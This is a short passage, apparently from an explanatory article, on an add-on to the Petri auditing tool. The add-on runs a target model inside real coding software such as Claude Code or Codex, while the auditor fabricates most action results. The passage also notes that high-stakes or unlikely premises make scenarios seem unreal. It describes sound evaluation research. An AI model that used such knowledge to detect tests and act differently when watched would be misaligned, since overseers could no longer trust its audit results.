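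Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that builds on this idea. It runs the target inside software that programmers actually use, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with that software's own system prompt and tools. The auditor no longer controls the system prompt or tools, but it still makes up the results of most of the target's actions. This suits tests of a finished product, while plain Petri is better for testing a specific suspicion in a scenario the researcher designs. Anthropic found that when a scenario has very high stakes or an unlikely premise, the task itself is the main thing that seems unreal, and real tools don't change that.
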